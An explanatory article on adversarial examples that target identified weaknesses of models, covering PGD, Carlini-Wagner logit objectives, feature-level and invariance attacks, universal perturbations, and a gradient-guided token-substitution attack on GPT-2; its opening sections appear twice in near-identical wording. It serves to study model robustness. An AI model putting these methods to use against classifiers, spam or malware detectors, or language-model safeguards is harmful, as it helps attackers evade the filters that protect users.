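# Adversarial examples aimed at known weaknesses of a model

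## What does it mean to aim an attack at a known weakness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The textbook case involves an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labels the new picture an ostrich. Researchers have also built such inputs for spam filters, speech recognisers, language models and game-playing programs.

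In most methods for building adversarial examples, the attacker repeatedly changes an input in whatever way raises the model's error until the model fails, and doesn't need to know why it failed. In a smaller line of research, researchers first identify a particular fault in the model or the software around it, then design an input that should trigger it. These attacks are relevant to security, but they also test the researchers' diagnosis, because an input designed from a wrong diagnosis has no special reason to work.

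### The formal definition

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input that it labels correctly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker may replace $x$ by any $x'$ in the set

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure that distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, only the largest change to any single pixel counts, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

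An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x')\neq f(x)$, but an output-targeted attack succeeds only when $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

The budget is a proxy for whether the right answer has stayed the same, which no formula can check. If no pixel changes by a visible amount, a picture of a dog still shows a dog. But a large, obvious change can also leave the right answer the same. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts an attack as successful whenever the network's label differs from the one a human would give. It limits the area of the change instead of how much each pixel changes, and its patches cover one sixteenth of the picture. Attacks on known weaknesses often make visible changes like these because the weakness often concerns something visible.

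Researchers also disagree about how the attacker should use the budget. Early researchers looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In their view, the smallest successful change measures how sensitive a model is, while a test of its security should plot accuracy against a growing budget.

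### One step of the standard attack

A neural network classifier ends in a list of scores, called logits, one for each label. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the result is, usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%.

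The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small repeated steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard generic attack. In the $\ell_\infty$ version one step is

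$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.01$. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. For an output-targeted attack one puts the chosen label $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the wrong answer falls. Attackers have other losses to choose from, but the loop stays the same.

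Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which made PGD a good way to measure robustness. I think the result also makes PGD poor at diagnosing weaknesses, since there seem to be a great many failures of about equal severity and PGD finds one of them without showing what went wrong.

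## What does it mean to aim an attack at a known weakness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the textbook case, an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of a dog. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labels the new picture an ostrich. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for spam filters, speech recognisers, language models and game-playing programs.

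Most methods for building adversarial examples are generic. The attacker repeatedly makes whatever change raises the model's error until the model fails, and doesn't need to know why it failed. In a smaller line of research, researchers first identify a particular fault in the model or in the software around it, then design an input that should trigger it. These attacks matter for security, but they also test the researchers' diagnosis, because an input designed from a wrong diagnosis has no particular reason to work.

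### The formal definition

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input that it labels correctly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition, in which the attacker may replace $x$ by any $x'$ in the set

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original. The subscript $p$ names the norm used to measure that distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, only the largest change to any single pixel counts, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

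An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x')\neq f(x)$. An output-targeted attack succeeds only when $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

The budget is a substitute for checking that the right answer is still the same, which no formula can do. If no pixel has changed visibly, a picture of a dog still shows a dog. But a large, obvious change can also leave the right answer the same. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts an attack as successful whenever the network's label differs from the one a human would give. It limits the area of the change, with patches that cover one sixteenth of the picture, instead of how much each pixel changes. Attacks on known faults often make visible changes too, because the fault often concerns something visible.

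Researchers also disagree about how an attacker should use the budget. Early work looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In their view, the smallest successful change measures how sensitive a model is, but a security test should plot its accuracy as the budget grows.

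### One step of the standard attack

A neural network classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the result is, usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when that probability is 1%.

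The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, the internal numbers it adjusts to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small repeated steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard generic attack. In the $\ell_\infty$ version one step is

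$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.01$. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. For an output-targeted attack one puts the chosen label $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the wrong answer falls. Attackers have other losses to choose from, but the loop stays the same.

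For several test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and in related runs the end points were about as far apart as random points in that region. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That makes PGD a good way to measure robustness but a poor way to diagnose a weakness, because there seem to be a great many failures of about equal severity and PGD finds one of them without showing what went wrong.

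Developers also use the same loop as a defence. In adversarial training, they attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

In most papers, a "targeted" attack is one that tries to make the model give a specific wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) define it that way in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, as does the US standards institute NIST (2025) in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. But researchers also write about targeting a fault in the model. Stevinson and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They formally define only attacks that aim for a chosen label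 as "targeted", but in the abstract they also describe perturbations "targeting one representation" inside the network.

The term "targeted attack" is also confusing because in older security usage it means an attack aimed at particular samples or users rather than at any sample or user. Biggio and Roli keep that meaning and call an attack that seeks a chosen wrong answer "error-specific" instead. "Targeted poisoning" also uses the older meaning and refers to corrupting the training data so that the model gets a few selected inputs wrong.

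Two longer names avoid the trouble. An output-targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, while a weakness-targeted attack starts from an identified fault, whatever wrong answer it is meant to produce. An experiment by Casper, Nadeau and colleagues on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, shows how an attack can be either, both or neither.

Researchers wanted a network to classify pictures of bees as flies. They first trained a small square patch, pixel by pixel, to cause this error. This attack was output-targeted only, because the patch looked like fine-grained noise and nobody could tell from it what the network had got wrong. They then trained a second patch through an image generator, which steers the search towards things that look like objects. This patch showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network wrongly associated coloured circles with flies. To test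 this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The traffic light attack was both weakness-targeted and output-targeted. It would have been weakness-targeted only if they had accepted any wrong label. Running PGD on the bee picture until the label changes to anything else is neither weakness-targeted nor output-targeted.

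Pasting an object into an image does not seem to be enough to make the network label the image as that object. In a baseline test that pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, across many images and classes, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%.

Whether an attack is aimed at a known weakness depends on how it was made, which may not be apparent from the pixels alone. Stevinson and colleagues built small linear networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the networks' representations of different classes had to overlap (superposition). They calculated the best perturbation from the geometry of the overlap, then ran PGD to search for one without using that calculation. The two perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction, although only the calculation explained why the attack worked. Their cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where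 1 means identical directions and random perturbations scored 0. Linear toy networks are the easiest setting for such a calculation, and nobody has an exact formula of that sort for a large photo classifier.

### Where a fault can lie

The most familiar kind of weakness is a learned association that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes a network that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food nearby, and treated noodles as evidence of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time.

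A fault can also lie in an internal component of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the total; the result is its activation. An attention head moves information from some positions in the input to others, and is part of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable task, such as repeating a name that occurred earlier in a sentence.

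A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often model it as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave an early reason to look beyond single neurons. The images that most activated random mixtures of neurons looked just as coherent as those that most activated individual neurons.

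Defences also have weaknesses. Biggio and Roli describe the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, with an added rule that rejects any input whose internal representation is too far from those of the training examples. The rule helped only against small perturbations. Larger ones moved the internal representation of a picture of a laundry detergent bottle so close to those of cups that the rule did not reject it, although a person would still see no cup in the picture.

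Other weaknesses lie in the code around the model. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, which text filters did not examine. The last kind of weakness is a blind spot in a policy, the rule that a game-playing program or robot uses to choose its next action. A blind spot is a kind of situation in which the policy chooses badly, often because that situation rarely came up in training.

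### How a fault becomes known

Researchers sometimes find a weakness by examining a model's internal activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes one way to do this for InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one set of activations from each. They arranged these on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce its average activation. The cells whose activations supported the label "great white shark" showed the expected water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. On Google's research blog, Carter (2019) suggested that the network might be confusing a baseball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth. Pasting part of a baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's label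 to "great white shark".

Error analysis doesn't require access to the model's internals. It involves collecting the model's ordinary mistakes and looking for what they have in common. Reading the code may be enough to find a fault in a published defence or in preprocessing.

Automated search can also find weaknesses. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced a method that searches for natural images that cause errors when pasted into other images. Without human involvement, the method reproduced attacks that earlier researchers had found by hand and found hundreds of further weaknesses. Unlike PGD, this kind of search produces results that a person can describe.

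None of these methods can certify that a model is sound. According to Liu and colleagues, defects visible in an explanation of a model show that it has a vulnerability, but finding no defects is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. NIST counts adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with knowledge of how it works, as white-box. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full scores or just the final label. According to NIST, recent techniques can still evade a classifier this way with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or being able to run one internal network of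 a larger system.

Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks a model knowing nothing about it. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, build an attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the original classifier, which is called transfer.

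Finding a fault may require different access to a model than using it does. Researchers had to look inside InceptionV1 to suspect that a baseball could mislead it, but anyone with an image editor can paste a baseball into a photograph.

### From generic attacks to diagnoses

The first adversarial examples against spam filters, in 2004, exploited the way linear filters add up a weight for each word. The natural plan was to change the words with the largest weights first. By the early 2010s, some researchers hoped that non-linear models would resist such attacks. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack suited linear models. After Biggio's group used gradients to attack non-linear models, Šrndić and Laskov showed that non-linear detectors were vulnerable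 too.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" while studying what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, and made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label every picture in their printed sample an ostrich. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Some examples transferred between networks, with those built for one small network fooling a larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of size 0.1 never fooled the larger network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, fooled it 4.3% of the time.

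A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon mn$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, the score shifts by 10.5, even though nobody would notice any single change. They used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single PGD step as large as the budget allows. One deep network had an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits under this attack, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%.

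Their attack was based on a diagnosis of neural networks in general, not of a fault in any one network, and the diagnosis has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that networks were unusually non-linear along the directions the attack uses. In the same year, activation atlases led to the baseball and noodle examples, each based on a describable fault in one particular network.

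## How is the target written into the attack?

Attacks that search for an input solve a problem of the form

$$\min_{x'\in S} J(x').$$

The objective $J$ is a number that falls as the input gets closer to causing the intended failure, and $S$ is the set of inputs the attacker allows. In untargeted PGD, $J$ is minus the loss for the correct label, and $S$ contains every picture within the perturbation budget. An attacker who knows of a weakness can use that knowledge to choose $J$, which defines what should go wrong in the model, or $S$, which limits the changes that may cause it. In the baseball attack on InceptionV1, researchers used their knowledge only to choose $S$. They allowed one kind of change, pasting in part of a baseball, so they had almost nothing to search for.

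### Objectives based on the model's scores

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog the logits 5.0 for "dog", 4.2 for "wolf" and 1.0 for "ostrich". These correspond to probabilities of about 68%, 31% and 1%. An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 0.8 between "dog" and "wolf", while an attack that must produce "ostrich" has to close a gap of 4.0.

The simplest objective for the "ostrich" attack is the target-class loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of "ostrich". It starts at 4.4 and falls as that probability rises. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the gap between logits instead. With $Z_i(x')$ for the logit of label $i$ and $t$ for the chosen wrong label, their objective is

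$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The inner maximum selects the highest-scoring class other than the target. At the start that is "dog", and $f=5.0-1.0=4.0$. Suppose a few steps lower "dog" to 3.9 and raise "ostrich" to 2.0. "Wolf", still at 4.2, is now the highest-scoring other class, so $f=4.2-2.0=2.2$ and the next step is chosen to reduce the gap between "wolf" and "ostrich". At $f=0$ the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes.

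The number $\kappa$ sets how far the search goes past that tie. With $\kappa=0$, the objective stops falling at the tie, and the model gets the picture wrong by the narrowest margin. With $\kappa=2$, the objective has to fall by 6.0 instead of 4.0, until "ostrich" leads by 2.0 and is about 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up. The extra confidence is useful when the attacker needs the picture to fool a second model. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the MNIST training data, and found that transfer between them rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% by $\kappa=20$.

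Their full attack adds the size of the change to the objective and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $c$ a constant. If $c$ is too small, the picture hardly moves. If it is too large, the search rushes towards the wrong label and makes bigger changes than it needs. They used a binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still produced the target label. The recipe has lasted: *Generating Adversarial Events* (2026) uses a logit margin with $\kappa$, a distance penalty and a binary search for the weight between them, although its inputs are streams of events in space and time instead of ordinary pictures.

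Using logits in $f$ makes the attack succeed much more often. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on handwritten digits, including this logit gap and the same gap measured in probabilities. When they picked the target label at random, the logit version always succeeded and the probability version succeeded 44% of the time. For the hardest target label of each digit, the probability version's success rate fell to 18%.

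Their analysis of two related objectives suggests why. Along a straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end. Using logits also let their attack get past defensive distillation, a defence that had made the gradients of the probabilities vanish.

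### When a higher loss doesn't mean a wrong answer

A problem with untargeted attacks is that the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on whether another label has overtaken it. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 picture. In the first, the correct label had a probability of 30% and the nearest rival had 20%, so the model still chose the correct label. In the second, the correct label had 35% but a rival had 57%, so the model got it wrong. The loss was higher for the first version (1.196 against 1.057), although only the second fooled the model.

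The logit margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct one, avoids this. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that the margin is negative for every correct prediction and zero or more for every error, counting ties as errors. According to *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, most existing attacks use the cross-entropy loss, the difference of logits, or a ratio based on that difference. The ratio divides the difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by the same constant doesn't change it.

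Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that a margin objective can still get stuck because it combines two conflicting goals. They split the search into stages. The first stage only lowers the probability of the correct label. Later stages lower the probabilities of the second, third and further-ranked labels in turn, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong one. Against five kinds of adversarially trained network, the staged attack caused on average 3.5 percentage points more errors than PGD and 3.8 more than Carlini and Wagner's attack. This modest gain came from changing the objective, with the same budget and total number of steps.

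The choice of objective matters more when the attacker has no gradients. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied black-box attacks that try small changes and keep the ones that help. If the attack aims only to lower the probability of the correct label, successive changes may raise the probability of different wrong labels, which wastes much of the effort. They call this class drift. To avoid it, they run the attack untargeted for a few steps, then target whichever wrong label is most probable at that point.

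On ResNet50, fixing a target raised the success rate of SimBA, an attack that tries one preset change at a time, from 43% to 70%, and that of Square Attack, which alters random squares, from 81% to 94%. In a longer run, Square Attack succeeded 85.0% of the time with the cross-entropy loss, 98.0% with the cross-entropy loss and a fixed target, and 98.7% with the margin loss alone. The margin loss already tracks the strongest wrong label at every step, so fixing a target added nothing. On two adversarially trained networks, fixing a target made no significant difference for either attack, because most pictures were either very easy to attack or impossible to attack within the budget, and a better-directed search doesn't help in either case.

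### Objectives inside the network

*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) points out that an objective based on the final scores does not specify what happens in earlier layers. Someone who suspects a fault in a particular layer can write the objective for that layer instead.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this by making one picture look like another to the network. They took a source picture $I_s$ and an unrelated guide picture $I_g$. With $\phi_k(I)$ for the activations of layer $k$ on picture $I$, they solved

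$$\min_I\;\|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta.$$

This formula contains no label. The search alters the source picture until its activations resemble those of the guide, without changing any colour value by more than $\delta$. The limit was usually 10 on the 0–255 scale, and nobody could see the guide in the result.

The labels changed anyway. On CaffeNet, an early image classifier, the attack matched activations near the output for 100 random pairs of pictures. The network never gave an altered picture its original label, and it gave 95% of them the guide's label. On several other networks, that share was between 97% and 100%. The activations also moved far enough that only 8% of the altered pictures stayed as close to their source, in activations, as two typical pictures of the source's class are to each other. Matching layers nearer the input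 needed a larger $\delta$, so the choice of layer affects the difficulty of the attack as well as the diagnosis.

The guide doesn't have to be a real picture. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same squared distance but lets the attacker specify any set of activations as the target. This gives a simple way to aim at one neuron or one feature. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. For a single neuron, $v$ has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere. The attacker can then set the target to the picture's present activations plus $a$ units of $v$ and minimise

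$$\|\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)-a\,v\|_2^2.$$

A positive $a$ raises the feature and a negative $a$ suppresses it. Suppose three neurons have activations 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7, and the researcher suspects the first of causing a mistake. The target could be 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7. The objective then reaches zero only if the first neuron rises to 2.0 and the other two stay unchanged. The researcher could instead maximise $v\cdot\phi_k(x')$, the amount of the feature present. This is easier, but it doesn't limit what the other neurons do, so one of them might cause a wrong answer.

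Hitting an internal target also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. If the suspect neuron's activation rises as planned but the label stays the same, the researcher learns something about the diagnosis that an attack on the final scores could not show.

### Changing the picture while the model's answer stays fixed

The attacks so far exploit a model that reacts too much to small changes, but a model can also react too little. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for pictures $x$ and $x^*$ that show different things to a person but produce identical activations in the model. This reverses the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the right answer changes while the model's answer stays the same.

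To find such pairs, the researchers built a classifier that can run backwards. Every layer is reversible, so the output contains as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as its logits, and the rest don't affect its prediction. They combined the logits from picture A with the remaining numbers from picture B and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like B but had exactly A's logits.

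So the numbers the classifier ignored held most of what a person would use to recognise the object. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, since the classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50, two ordinary networks. ResNet152 can't be run backwards, so the researchers used gradients to match the logits of one picture to those of another, much as Sabour and colleagues had done. ResNet152 failed in the same way, though the logits matched only approximately.

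The combined picture counts as an ordinary adversarial example when compared with B, because it still shows what B shows but the model now gives it A's label. If it is compared with A instead, the content has changed completely and the model's label has stayed the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training loss. Cross-entropy rewards a network for predicting the label, and once a few features do that well, using others does little to reduce the loss. To test this, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated which digit it was. Networks trained on these pictures made no errors on the training set. When the researchers removed the pixel, an ordinary ResNet got 74% of the digits wrong and the reversible network 57%, although the digits were as clear as before.

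They then changed the loss so that a second classifier was trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network was trained to make that classifier fail. This pushes the information about the label into the logits. The reversible network's error without the pixel fell from 57% to 35%, and in a similar test with background textures it fell from 74% to 60%. The repaired network was still wrong far more often than a network that had learned the shapes of digits would be.

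### Which changes are allowed

The other half of the specification is the set $S$, whose most common form is a limit on changes to the pixels. Besides the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, attackers use the $\ell_0$ count, which limits how many pixels change but lets each one change by any amount.

Gradients can't directly minimise the number of changed pixels, so Carlini and Wagner eliminated pixels one at a time. They ran their $\ell_2$ attack with every pixel free, and estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying the size of its change by the gradient at that pixel. They reset the least useful pixel to its original value, fixed it there, and ran the attack again. They repeated this until the attack failed, then kept the last set of free pixels that had worked. No pixel could easily be removed from that set, although a different, smaller set might exist.

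A researcher who already knows where the weakness lies can fix the free pixels beforehand. Let $m$ be a mask, a grid with a 1 for every pixel that may change and a 0 for every other, and let $p$ hold the new values. The altered picture is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the ones cover only the background, the object stays untouched. If they form a square, $p$ is a patch. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch that covers one sixteenth of the area measures 56 by 56. To make a patch that works on many pictures and in many positions, the attacker minimises the average objective over a sample of both.

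A mask controls where the change goes but not what it looks like. In the bee experiment, the image generator restricted $S$ further by limiting the change's appearance. There are many other ways to restrict $S$. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests a black-box search on changes to the full image, to a few pixels, and to the image's frequency components, as well as on low-resolution changes and changes made of squares.

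The attacker can also require a single perturbation to work on many inputs. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) describes earlier universal perturbations, which fool a model on almost any image but don't control which wrong label it gives. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) sought a fixed pattern that would make the model label any picture of an ostrich "zebra" but would not change its labels when added to pictures of other things.

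Each step of their search used a batch in which half the pictures came from the source class, ostriches, and half from other classes. They computed the gradient towards "zebra" for the ostriches and towards the correct label for each of the other pictures. They rescaled the gradients so that neither half dominated, averaged them, took a step, and projected the pattern back into the budget. The gradients differ from picture to picture, and averaging keeps mostly what they have in common.

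They tried ten such pairs of classes on four networks, changing no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255. On new pictures of the source class, the average success rate ranged from 71% on Inception-v3 to 86% on MobileNet-V2. The pattern was much less selective than intended, as between 24% and 37% of pictures from other classes also received the target label. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, this share reached 56% on one network. A pattern that turns ostriches into zebras therefore seems to rely largely on content that the model classifies as "zebra" in any picture, and less on anything specific to ostriches.

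### Text has no small changes

An attacker can use gradients to decide whether to make a pixel slightly brighter or darker. Gradients can't be applied to text in the same way, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. Trying every replacement isn't practical either. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so an attacker choosing just three tokens has more than 100 trillion possible combinations.

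Inside the model, however, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Embeddings are points in a continuous space, where gradients exist, but nearly every point in that space lies between tokens and corresponds to no text. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted a method from research on prompt design that gets around this problem by keeping two versions of the input.

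The algorithm keeps a continuous version of the text, whose points can be anywhere in the embedding space. At each step, it makes a second version by replacing each point with the nearest real token embedding. It computes the gradient on this second version and uses it to update the continuous one. After the last step, it replaces the points with the nearest token embeddings once more and converts those tokens to text.

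Updating the continuous version lets small steps add up. With two tokens at positions 0 and 1 on a line, three steps of 0.2 from 0 towards 1 bring the continuous version to 0.6, and the nearest token switches from the one at 0 to the one at 1. If the algorithm updated the projected version instead, each step would go from 0 to 0.2 and be projected back to 0, so the token would never change.

García-Carrasco and colleagues multiply the gradient by a mask with one entry for each token, so that only chosen positions can change. They used this method to study how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms, with a margin loss and $\kappa$ as the objective. The mask matters more for text than for pictures because swapping a word can change the right answer, and no norm in embedding space will prevent that. Researchers therefore need to limit changes to positions where they can still determine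 the right answer. They also need to run the model on the finished text, the only reliable check, because the gradient is a local estimate and may poorly predict the effect of a distant token.

### What a narrower target costs

Every input that makes a model answer "ostrich" also makes it answer something other than "dog", but the reverse isn't true. Requiring one particular label can therefore only reduce the number of solutions, so the nearest one can't be closer than before. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each of the three distance columns below comes from a separate attack that minimised that distance and always succeeded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the success rate of the one-step fast gradient sign method.

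| Required answer | Pixels changed | $\ell_2$ distance | Largest single change | Success of the one-step attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any wrong label | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 100% |
| A random wrong label | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 | 2% |
| The least likely label | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.010 | 0% |

How much more a targeted attack must change the picture depends on how the change is measured. Aiming for the least likely label, rather than accepting any wrong one, meant changing about 100 times as many pixels, but the largest change to any one pixel was only two and a half times as big. The 5,200 pixels changed to reach the least likely label were still less than 6% of the picture.

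A gap in logits is not yet a distance in pixels. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change, treats the boundary between two labels as flat and estimates the distance to it as

$$\frac{|Z_k-Z_y|}{\|\nabla Z_k-\nabla Z_y\|_2},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $k$ the wrong one. In the dog example, the gap to "wolf" is 0.8. If the gradient difference for "wolf" has length 2, the estimated distance is 0.4. If the one for "ostrich" has length 20, its gap of 4.0 gives a distance of only 0.2, and "ostrich" is the easier target. Usually a label with a low score will be harder to reach, but the logits alone don't settle it.

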